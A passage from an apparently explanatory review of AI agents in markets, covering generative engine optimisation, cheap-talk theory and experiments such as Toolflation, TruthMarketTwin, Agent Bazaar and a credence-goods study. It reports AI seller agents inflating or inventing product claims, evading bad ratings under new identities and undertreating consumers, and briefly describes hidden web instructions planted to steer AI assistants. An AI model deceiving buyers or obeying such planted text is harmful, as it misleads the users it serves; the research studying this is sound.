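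Whether publishers eventually stop revising their text depends on how the system divides credit among documents. In simulations with five publishers, the competition almost never settled within 1,000 rounds if the most relevant document got all the credit. It settled much more often if small improvements brought small gains. Dekel and colleagues prove that it always settles under one such rule, in which a document's credit rises linearly with its relevance relative to the other documents. Under a second rule, softmax, it settled in every simulation where the answer drew on all five documents. Softmax has the same form as the formula for agents' choices in the ACES shopping experiments. But it can lead to endless revisions if it reacts strongly enough to small differences in relevance, because nearly all the credit then goes to the most relevant document.

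The proof for the straight-line rule assumes that the system uses every publisher's document. AI search engines retrieve only a few pages from the web, so a tiny edit can change whether a page is retrieved. In the simulations, the competition settled less often when the system used fewer documents. It therefore seems more likely to settle in a small specialist market than on the open web.

Competition for buyer agents' orders may also be closer to winner-takes-all, since agents usually buy just one product per request. Sales are still spread between sellers if a model's choices vary. But in the ACES experiments, an extra 0.1 stars was usually enough for GPT-4.1 to choose a listing over seven otherwise identical ones. Sellers competing for that model's orders therefore have a strong incentive to be slightly ahead.

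Stability is not always better for users. In most of the simulations, winner-takes-all produced more relevant answers and citations than the smoother rules, but left publishers worse off. However, when the answer relied only on publishers' documents and not on the system's own knowledge, winner-takes-all made the answers less relevant. The model does not measure whether users receive accurate information, because it represents each document as a point in space and measures only distances between points.

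### When rewriting helps buyers

The case for GEO is that a better page helps the buyer even if the seller gains nothing. Suppose four kettle makers all replace "whisper-quiet" with a noise level in decibels, measured by a named laboratory. Their average position in AI answers cannot improve, but an agent can now find the quietest kettle for someone who wants one. Puerto and colleagues' measure would show no gain, because it tracks the order of citations and not whether buyers get the right product.

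Martinez reports that the two most reliable influences on whether an AI system cites a page are how well the page answers the request and where it appears in the model's input. An experiment with 252,000 trials found that explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone had little effect. Stuffing a page with keywords either had no effect or did harm. A seller who followed this evidence would answer buyers' questions on the page and keep its prices up to date.

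Corchón's model can include such benefits by letting the prize grow with the contestants' effort. Suppose each dollar the four kettle makers spend on GEO adds 50 cents to their combined profit, because clearer pages persuade more people to buy a kettle. Each dollar then effectively costs only 50 cents, so each seller spends $37.50 instead of $18.75. The prize grows from $100 to $175, but competition raises the sellers' total spending by the same $75, so each still keeps only $6.25. Any lasting benefit goes to buyers who find a better kettle.

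However, an invented number may work as well as a measured one. Martinez warns that a made-up statistic can make a page more likely to be reused, and suggests four tests for acceptable generative engine optimisation (GEO). The facts must stay true, the evidence must be checkable, the page must not contain hidden commands, and the seller must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. An AI system that sees only the finished page can often check only for hidden commands.

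### What sellers do in practice

Sellers have good reason to worry about AI recommendations. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name. But when people asked for a type of product without naming one, it suggested the startups' products only 3.32% of the time.

Many companies now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) to these sellers. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026) describes the Chinese market, where GEO packages cost from 9.9 yuan (less than $2) to several thousand yuan. Providers promise a place among the top three recommendations in assistants such as Doubao, Kimi and DeepSeek, sometimes within weeks. They send screenshots as proof, but these are weak evidence because the answer can change with the model, the wording or the user's account. Some providers also flood the web with false information. In the United States,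 the GEO company Profound raised $55 million in 2025, and Evertune raised $15 million. This funding shows that investors expect demand for GEO, but it isn't evidence that GEO works.

Other companies try to influence the websites that AI systems read. In *The New Search War* (Watson, 2026), the co-founder of a public relations firm argues that press coverage is the way to appear in AI answers. That is a sales pitch, since his firm sells help with getting coverage. One study found that AI search engines draw heavily on third-party coverage, but according to Martinez, the study had industry support and did not test whether gaining coverage leads to more recommendations.

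Sellers can influence AI answers by placing text on other people's websites. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. A likely reason for the difference is that nobody else had written about the invented concept. If so, a seller could more easily shape answers about its own new product name than get onto a list of the best kettles.

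#### Planted instructions

Some sellers go beyond ordinary GEO. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns marketers about hidden instructions that influence which suppliers an AI assistant picks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 11,700 pages on 2,034 hosts (roughly, separate websites) with text meant to override an AI system's earlier instructions. It also reports 985 pages on 144 hosts with phrases addressed to AI systems, such as "if you are an AI". Some pages may be in both groups.

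People hide such text where visitors don't see it, including in comments in a page's code. These counts are tiny compared with the size of the web, and many of the instructions have nothing to do with shopping, such as one that promotes a job candidate. The method also relies on recognisable wording, so it would miss a false product claim or an instruction phrased as ordinary advice.

#### Evidence on traffic

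Few studies have measured whether GEO brings in visitors. Martinez describes one website that optimised some of its pages for AI. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose, to 3.5 times, because ChatGPT itself was growing. After adjusting for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.54). In a more cautious check, they repeated the analysis as if the changes had happened at another time. This gave a p-value of 0.16, so the effect may be due to chance.

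A company study reports a 20% increase in traffic compared with a control group after a large-scale rollout. Martinez treats this as rare evidence from a live service, but notes that the company gave too little detail on group sizes and statistical uncertainty. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only one website's gain, some of which may have come at the expense of rivals.

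## How inflated listings stop informing buyers

An agent that cannot measure a kettle's noise may trust an invented figure as much as a true one. But if every seller claims 40 decibels, the figure no longer helps anyone find a quiet kettle. Economic theory explains why sellers may all end up making the same claims. In a 2026 experiment with real products, AI sellers running on each of the five models tested claimed more and more, and one model's listings became almost useless to buyers.

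### When a claim carries no information

A claim is cheap talk if it is free to make and the listener cannot check it. Suppose half of all kettles are quiet. Buyers value a quiet kettle at $60 and a noisy one at $30, and every kettle costs $50. If only the sellers of quiet kettles wrote "quiet" in their listings, buyers could look for the word and gain $10 on each purchase. But the sellers of noisy kettles would then add the word too. Once everyone uses it, a "quiet" kettle is worth $45 on average, so nobody should pay $50 for one. The sellers of quiet kettles lose their sales as well, even though buyers value those kettles at more than $50.

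Ball and Gao (2025) give the general argument in *Checking Cheap Talk*. The buyer either buys or doesn't, and the seller wants the sale whatever the quality. If one message led to more sales than another, every seller would send it. So in equilibrium, all messages lead to the same chance of a sale, and buyers do what they would have done without any message.

Cheap talk can inform people whose interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a model in which the better-informed person reports only a range that contains the truth. A mechanic who wants you to spend slightly more than you need to might be credible about whether a repair is large or small, but not about its exact extent. The closer the two people's interests, the more informative the reports can be.

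Even a seller who always wants a sale can sometimes be credible. Suppose a shop sells a blue kettle and a red one and earns the same on each. Buyers know only that each kettle's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so they expect 50. If the shop says the blue one is better, they should expect 67 for blue and 33 for red. The shop has no reason to lie, because the opposite claim would help the red kettle just as much. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such comparisons can be credible even if the seller is completely biased. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) find that a seller with many similar products can do no better with cheap talk than to name its best one.

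This doesn't help much when each seller has one product and wants agents to choose it over rival products. A kettle seller, for example, gains nothing by calling a rival's kettle better. The seller could credibly say that its own kettle is better on noise than on speed, but only by admitting a weakness, and in most listings it has room to claim that the kettle is both quiet and fast.

#### Checking and the cost of lying

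Claims become more useful if the buyer can check one of them. Suppose a kettle has a 50% chance of being quiet and, independently, a 50% chance of being durable. It is worth $80 with both features, $40 with one and nothing with neither, and it costs $30. A buyer who checks one feature at random, and buys if the kettle has it, makes a purchase half the time and gains $15 on average. If the seller names the kettle's better feature and the buyer checks that one, the buyer makes a purchase 75% of the time and gains $17.50 on average. Ball and Gao show that this can be an equilibrium even though the seller pays nothing to send the message.

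Fines, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying can also discourage people from lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds that people then still exaggerate, but their claims still convey some information. Listeners allow for the exaggeration, which puts honest people at a disadvantage. If buyers subtract ten points from every seller's rating of its own product, a product with an honest rating looks ten points worse than it is.

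In Kartik's model, sellers make nearly truthful claims when the cost of lying is high. As that cost approaches zero, claims become extremely inflated, and many sellers of different quality make the same claims. Markets run by AI sellers have shown both patterns.

### An experiment with real tools

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built markets where AI sellers could make false claims without penalty. The products were scrapers and similar tools that collect data from websites and that other programs can call. Such tools suit the experiment because researchers can run them to find out what they do.

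The researchers chose ten popular Amazon tools and ten popular Instagram tools from Apify, an online store. The Amazon group included two product scrapers, several tools for search results, bestseller lists and reviews, and a database of sellers' contact details. Each question was about one field, such as the price, of one product or account. Each platform had 360 questions, covering 12 fields for each of 30 products or accounts.

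Before opening the markets, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions and the second best 83%, while four tools could answer none. Someone who picked a suitable tool whenever one existed would succeed on 98% of the Amazon questions, and someone who picked at random would succeed on 28%. The figures for Instagram were 94% and 35%.

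In each round, a buyer agent received all 360 questions, each in a new session. It saw the ten descriptions in random order under code names, and otherwise knew only that the tools cost the same. It had to pick one tool and could not switch. The researchers then looked up whether that tool would have returned the answer.

Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description between rounds, within the store's 300-character limit. The seller saw the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of the tool's output. It also saw all the current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. Its instructions gave it one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The sellers never saw the questions and had no memory of earlier rounds.

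The buyers were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, both mainly programming products. Each market had ten sellers, all running the same model: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Combining two platforms, two buyers and five seller models gave 20 markets. Each began with the vendors' own descriptions and continued for 19 rounds of rewriting. Including repeats of two markets, the buyers made 166,320 choices.

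#### How the researchers measured inflation

Tang and colleagues call the growth of claims "toolflation". They used these measures:

- Claimed fields are the fields, out of 12, that a description promises. Vague phrases such as "all product data" do not count.
- Unsupported claims are claimed fields that are missing from the output record the seller saw.
- Overclaimed fields are claimed fields that the tool returns for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts.
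- Task success is the percentage of questions for which the chosen tool returns the requested field.
- The first-listed share is how often a buyer picks the tool at the top of the list. It would be 10% if position made no difference.

Suppose a seller claims that its tool finds price, rating and stock. The seller's record shows only a price and a rating, and across 30 products the tool finds ratings for just 10 and never finds stock. The stock claim is unsupported, and rating and stock are overclaimed. The seller had evidence against the stock claim but could not have known that the tool would miss most ratings.

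A single record is imperfect evidence, since a field may be missing for one product and present for others. The researchers' two measures are more convincing together than either is alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the claimed fields in every market, although it was also one of the seller models. Claude Opus 5 repeated the task on a random sample of descriptions, and its decisions matched 97% of Gemini's for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

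### What the sellers wrote

In all 20 markets, the sellers ended up claiming more fields than the vendors had. The table gives averages per description over the last five rounds. Each range covers the four markets with that seller model.

| Seller model | Claimed fields | Unsupported claims | Overclaimed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4–3.1 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4–3.0 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.4–1.1 |
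| Grok 4.6 | 3.7–4.9 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.9–1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.5–3.5 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.1–8.8 | 3.4–4.9 | 4.2–6.2 |

Toolflation was mild under the first four models. Most of the added fields appeared in the sellers' own records. The vendors' Amazon descriptions already averaged 0.5 unsupported claims, so the sellers added few new ones, but they kept the old ones. Accuracy still suffered because the vendors had overclaimed only 0.4 fields on Amazon and 0.2 on Instagram.

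With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claimed fields were missing from the records. The history of the seller-contact database, a tool that cannot answer any of the 360 questions, shows how this could happen. The table follows the tool through one market, with Claude Code as the buyer.

| Round | How the seller described the tool | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Database of sellers' contact details | 0 |
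| 2 | Seller, store and product scraper | 0 |
| 4 | Product and seller scraper | 10 |
| 6 | Product scraper | 17 |
| 8 | Database of sellers' contact details | 0 |
| 12 | Product scraper | 40 |
| 19 | Product scraper | 35 |

The seller got customers only by pretending to offer a different product. When the four other models acted as the seller and the buyer stayed the same, this tool ended with a description of a seller database and no customers.

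### What happened to buyers and the best tools

The next table shows task success and the share of choices in which buyers picked the most capable tool, again over the last five rounds. Where success is a range, its two ends are the results for the two buyer agents. The shares are averages of the two agents.

| Descriptions by | Success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Amazon | Success, Instagram | Best tool's share, Instagram |
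|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 87–89% | 63% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 70% | 78–92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 49% | 89–92% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 47% | 90–93% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 21% | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 11% | 40% | 16% |

Mild toolflation did little harm to buyers. Success rose in 11 of the 16 markets and never fell by more than seven points. A description that names specific fields helps buyers tell capable tools apart, so rewriting can benefit buyers when most of the added claims are true.

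Sellers fared worse than buyers. In seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model, the most capable tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points. Under mild toolflation, these sales went to other capable tools, so buyers were hardly affected. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the most capable tool received 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's, yet Codex still succeeded 83% of the time. A tool's sales therefore depended less on its quality than on how well its description suited a particular buyer.

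Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, success fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Buyers picked the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time, compared with 8–25% in the other markets. By the end, a quarter to two fifths of the questions went to tools that could answer fewer than one in ten.

On Amazon, a random pick would succeed 28% of the time and a perfect one 98%, so information about the products could raise buyers' success by up to 70 percentage points. The vendors' descriptions raised it by about 60 points, but the final Gemini descriptions raised it by only about two.

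#### Why buyers picked the first tool

When listings look the same, agents need some other way to choose. *Advertising to Agents* tested this with pairs of identical tool listings. Two small versions of GPT-5.4 picked the first one about 86% of the time. In a less controlled test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. For one of the GPT-5.4 models, the bias toward the first listing disappeared when only one tool covered the right region or language for the task.

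Picking the first tool did not add to the damage in Toolflation, because the order was random and buyers who could not tell the tools apart had no better option. In a real store, whoever sets the order would gain a lot of power once the listings became uninformative. Buyers would do well if the store ranked tools by reliability, but badly if it sold the top place to the highest bidder.

A good seller cannot stand out by making verifiable claims if buyers don't check them. In *Advertising to Agents*, agents chose a tool about as often when its listing added a specification, such as a forecast's grid resolution, as when it called the tool "world-class". The agents had no way to test the specification before choosing.

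### Why the descriptions became alike

The Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions. The average similarity between two descriptions, measured by shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8. It stayed below 0.3 under the other models. In one Amazon round, the descriptions of six of the ten tools opened with the same sentence, taken from a product scraper.

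Copying is a natural strategy for sellers who don't know how buyers choose, because the winner's text is their best clue. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes "mimicking the winner" in search-ranking contests among people, among AI systems and between the two. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) simulated such contests with small language models writing the documents. The models reduced the variety of the documents more than students had in an earlier contest. The model used to write the documents also affected the outcome more than the system used to rank them, much as the seller model did in Toolflation.

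But repeated optimisation does not always make texts alike. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 rounds of rewriting in six areas, including shop products, news and books. In each round, one model ranked the documents, a statistical method identified five features typical of the top tenth, and another model rewrote about 29% of the rest to match those features. The documents' similarity hardly changed. For shop products, it fell from 0.731 to 0.720, where 1 means identical content.

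The difference is probably because Gao and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve facts and invent nothing. The descriptions of a review tool and a product scraper can share a tone and still list different functions. They become interchangeable only if one lists the other tool's functions as its own.

In the simulation, having the features of a winner became a weaker sign of quality, though most documents didn't get worse. Documents that resembled the winners had tended to be slightly better, according to a separate AI judge, but this correlation weakened in all six areas. For general web questions, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers aimed the rewriting at random features instead, in three of the areas, the correlation barely changed in two and fell less in the third. The correlations were small from the start, so users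 would have lost little.

### Asking sellers to be accurate

Tang and colleagues repeated two of the Amazon markets for ten rounds with different seller instructions. Claude Code was the buyer in both, and the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash in one and GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. In one version, they added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returns and not to claim fields it does not deliver. In another, they told sellers their revenue depended entirely on being selected. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged over the last five rounds.

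| Instruction | Task success | Unsupported claims | Similarity | First-listed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 3.9 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Accuracy sentence added | 94% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 11% |
| Revenue at stake | 30% | 5.4 | 0.96 | 68% |

The added sentence alone prevented the collapse, so Gemini 3.8 Flash could evidently identify the claims its tools did not support. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much the same under all three instructions.

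*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found instructions far less effective. The researchers had AI merchants write listings for products from real brand catalogues. The merchants knew only some of each product's true features and could add others. The researchers told them to be honest but also pressed them to win or to match their rivals. Between 63% and 80% of the added features were false, depending on the model and the type of pressure. Rewording the honesty instruction across six versions did not reliably help.

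The two results may be compatible. Yang and colleagues used older models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, and gave them conflicting instructions. Tang and colleagues never combined the request for accuracy with the warning about revenue. Their sentence also named the exact mistake to avoid, and each seller had a record to check its claims against. But they tested only one platform and one buyer agent, so relying on such a sentence elsewhere would be risky.

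A more basic problem is that the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions. A vendor whose tool answers no questions would lose its customers by adding the sentence, and the buyers who would benefit from it have no say.

### How far the results apply to real markets

Most tool descriptions today appear to be accurate. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. A checker built on a language model found mismatches in 9.93% of cases. Many of these descriptions claimed functions that did not exist, while others were vague or did not disclose side effects, such as storing a user's queries. Some mismatches probably arose because a developer changed the code and forgot to update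 the description. Severe toolflation would therefore be a large change from current conditions.

The experiment also removed several things that could protect buyers. Sellers could not compete on price. Buyers could not try a second tool after a failure, remember which tools had worked, or see how popular each one was, so a tool's reputation did not suffer even if it failed every time. Buyers also could not see what inputs a tool accepts, as real agents normally can. The contact database takes a category and a country, so an agent with a specific product in mind might have noticed that it was the wrong tool. The researchers left these details out so that only the descriptions could change buyers' choices, but the drop to 30% is probably larger than it would be in a real store as a result.

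The drop also depends on how much the products differ. The researchers selected tools by popularity, so the Amazon ten included four that answer no questions. If all ten had answered between 80% and 90% of the questions, the drop would have been only a few points, even with completely uninformative listings. The danger is greatest when buyers must choose among good and useless products that they cannot tell apart in advance.

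#### Who wins a race to inflate

Severe toolflation is not a strict prisoner's dilemma, because some sellers gain from it. Buyers made 360 choices per round whatever the sellers wrote, so a seller could gain sales only by taking them from other sellers. The contact database was never picked when the descriptions were accurate, but was picked 35 times in the last round, almost exactly the 36 that each of ten tools would get if buyers chose at random. Its seller has no reason to want everyone to stop inflating their descriptions. The sellers of good tools lost business, and the rest of the harm fell on buyers. If buyers could have left the market, the sellers of weak tools might eventually have lost too.

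False claims can also help sellers elsewhere. Yang and colleagues showed AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the false listing had only one invented feature, even the most resistant of four models chose it 80% of the time.

Cheap talk theory predicts that if nothing restrains sellers, they will all make whatever claims attract buyers. In 16 of the 20 Toolflation markets, sellers stopped well short of that, even though the rewards were the same. They behaved as if, in Kartik's terms, lying made them worse off. The market did not penalize lying, so the restraint must have come from the models or the software around them, most likely from how developers trained the models. The results therefore show that competition can make listings useless without anyone asking for deception, but not that it inevitably does.

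This restraint may not last if vendors can choose their seller model. Of the five models, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been the most profitable for a vendor with a weak tool. Because all the sellers in each market used the same model, the experiment cannot show whether one such vendor would take sales from more honest rivals, or whether those rivals would copy its claims.

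## Deception, hidden quality and reputation in simulated markets

The buyers in the Toolflation experiment had no ratings and could not get refunds. Most real shops offer ratings and refunds, so a seller who lies risks losing customers or paying compensation. In simulated markets, ratings alone have protected AI buyers inconsistently. Rules that make sellers pay for false claims or failed work have protected them better, but researchers have tested these rules in only a few settings.

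### How hidden quality drives out good products

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can shrink when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose three people each want to sell a car, and every car is worth $1,000 more to a buyer than to its owner:

| Car | Lowest price the owner accepts | Value to a buyer |
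|---|---|---|
| Good | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Average | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Poor | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. The owner of the good car refuses that price and withdraws. The two remaining cars are worth $5,500 on average, so the owner of the average car withdraws too. Only the poor car sells. Nobody has lied, but two sales that would each have created $1,000 of value do not happen.

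Ratings can help buyers avoid sellers who cheated earlier customers, but they deter only sellers who care about future sales. One study of eBay found that negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. A guarantee that makes the seller pay for each false claim avoids this weakness because it also covers the last sale.

### A test of ratings and guarantees

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested both remedies in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The platform fixed the prices:

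| | Cost to make | Price | Value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller earns $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high quality. The deceived buyer loses $4. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and then rate the seller up or down.

Ratings were the only protection in one version of the market, while the other also let sellers attach a "warrant" to a listing, which put $8 at stake on a claim of high quality. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller who lies under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly whenever p is above one quarter.

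The table shows averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low quality sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, the share of fakes among products sold fell from 13% to 3%. But most of the buyers' extra gain, $594 of $709, came from sellers making more genuine high-quality products (365 instead of 216). With ratings only, sellers had left more than a third of their production budget unspent, for reasons that are unclear.

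The totals also imply that no seller lost a stake. Sellers' profits are exactly what they would be if every fake had earned its full $6, and buyers' gains include the full $4 loss on each. The remaining fakes may have carried no warrant, buyers may have failed to challenge them, or the totals may leave out the penalties. If the totals are complete, the warrants worked by changing what sellers chose to make, and no seller had to forfeit a stake.

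The experiment provides weaker evidence about ratings, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, and did. No seller ever lost a customer over a bad rating, so one who cared only about profit should have lied about every product. GPT-4o lied far less often, although the rate was unstable. In another set of runs with ratings only, 26% of the products listed were fakes. Sellers were told that a higher rating "may attract more buyers", which could explain some of the restraint.

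#### Last rounds, new names and financial pressure

Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in the ratings-only market what they would do in hypothetical situations. When told to imagine that the market was about to close, sellers always chose to switch to low quality, though a hypothetical answer is weak evidence of what they would do. When told to imagine that fraud had ruined their record, they chose to start again under a clean identity 63% of the time. Sellers also did this in the market itself, about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

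In another test, the researchers posted bad news in a channel where sellers could message each other. Depending on the run, the news was that platform fees had risen, rivals had cut their prices, or a loan payment was due. The table shows how many fakes the sellers sold.

| News | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

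Warrants made little difference in the price war, but five runs are too few to tell whether they failed. Sellers under pressure sold far fewer fakes than the 46 sold in the calm, ratings-only market. Pressure probably did not make them more honest, because the two tests also differed in another way: the sellers in the calm market apparently had no message channel.

### One deceiver with many names

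Ratings lose much of their force if a seller can drop a damaged name and pick up a new one. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated such an attack on a used-car market. (Their framework also includes a market in which firms undercut one another's prices.)

The market had 12 sellers and 12 buyers and ran for 50 rounds. Depending on the run, one deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the 12 seller identities. It sold only poor cars, described them as better ones, and varied its writing style so the listings would not look related. In each round, a buyer saw up to five random listings with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and could buy one car or none. The rating was the share of positive votes among the seller's last ten. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver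 replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were each tested as buyers, with three runs per setting. With three false identities, the deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue, whichever model was buying. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%. Those nine made up three quarters of the sellers, so the buyers mostly avoided them. The buyers could have done better, because honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings while the false identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5.

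Even a small share of bad purchases can cancel much of what buyers gain from good ones. A car in mint condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer and costs at least $42,500, so the buyer gains at most $7,500 from an honest sale. A poor car is worth $5,000, so a buyer who pays $42,500 for one loses $37,500, which is the most a buyer could gain from five honest sales.

Buyers also bid less, making about ten bids per round when the deceiver had three identities and six when it had nine. Distrust may have shrunk the market, as in the lemons problem, or buyers may have bid less because there were fewer good cars, since the false identities replaced honest sellers, whose number fell from nine to three.

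Buyers did better when given simple instructions to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check the seller's rating and look for patterns across listings. With Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer and six false identities, these instructions cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% and took buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to shop in this market. Its rate of detecting false identities rose only from 88% to 92%, but the deceiver's identities increased from three to about seven during training.

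Because Karten and colleagues programmed the deceiver to lie, their results show how well AI buyers cope with fraud but not how often AI sellers would commit it.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

Ratings can expose cheating only when buyers recognise it. A driver may never find out that a mechanic replaced a working part. Economists call car repair, medical treatment and legal advice credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what was needed.

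In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a standard laboratory version of this market. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and gains 10 if the expert solves it. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds of problem. A cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. Consumers see the experts' prices for both treatments, then either choose an expert or stay out of the market and earn 1.6.

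The expert alone knows which problem the consumer has, and can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment is giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.
- Overtreatment is giving the expensive treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging is giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

When the market lasted one round and had no rules, consumers almost always stayed away unless experts were instructed to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. In that case, experts charged so little that they lost money. A liability rule, which forced experts to solve the problem, brought every consumer into the market, whatever instructions the experts had.

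In markets that lasted 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most consumers entered the market even without liability, but the experts kept cheating. Consumers appeared to judge offers by price and ignore whether the expert would profit from cheating them.

#### Comparison with people

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had already run this experiment with people in a 2011 study. The table compares how often consumers with big problems received the cheap treatment in the repeated markets. In some markets, consumers could recognise an expert they had used before, and in others they could see which treatment they received, which rules out overcharging.

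| Protection | People | GPT-5.1, no objective given | GPT-5.1, told to maximise own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Recognisable experts | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Visible treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Each protection made people cheat less, and the two together halved undertreatment. The protections had little effect on GPT-5.1, which undertreated nearly everyone or nearly no one depending on its instructions. Being recognisable made the experts without an objective undertreat less but overcharge more, in 100% of cases instead of 62%.

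Visible treatment should help because it lets experts signal honesty through their prices. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so has no reason to give the wrong one. In the repeated markets, GPT-5.1 experts did not use this signal. In the one-round markets, the experts told to maximise their own payoff did set equal margins, but no consumers chose them.

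Trade was also more concentrated among the AI agents than among people. In the markets with no protection, experts who had any customers served an average of 1.5 of the four consumers when the participants were human, and 3.0 when they were GPT-5.1 agents with no objective. The average price was 4.66 with GPT-5.1 and 5.35 with people. A likely reason is that the four AI consumers were copies of one model and all looked for the lowest price.

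Erlei and Meub also report that these AI markets were more efficient than the human ones, at 0.47 compared with 0.13, where 1 is the best possible result. That comparison is misleading because the two figures have different baselines. The human experts could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market, while the AI experts earned nothing without customers. Total income per round was almost the same, at 14.6 for GPT-5.1 and 14.3 for people.

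Even the 14.6 is doubtful, because the whole market can expect to earn at most 12 per round if half the problems are big and experts give everyone the cheap treatment. Probably more than half of the AI consumers' problems happened to be small. Differences in income between these markets may therefore reflect luck. The rates of undertreatment don't depend on the mix of problems, because they count only consumers with big ones.

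### Why seller agents deceive

An AI seller may deceive because of its instructions, because its developer trained it to win sales, or because deception is profitable in its market. These causes need different remedies, and most experiments combine at least two of them.

#### Instructions

The credence-goods experiment gives the clearest evidence on how instructions affect fraud. With no stated objective, GPT-5.1 already undertreated close to 100% of the time, so telling it to maximise its own payoff hardly increased the rate. Telling it to care about fairness nearly eliminated undertreatment. The fairness result is consistent with Toolflation, where a single sentence asking for accuracy kept listings informative.

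The version without an objective could still influence the model, because it told the model to find a strategy for the game and reminded experts that they had no legal obligation to solve the consumer's problem.

#### Training to win sales

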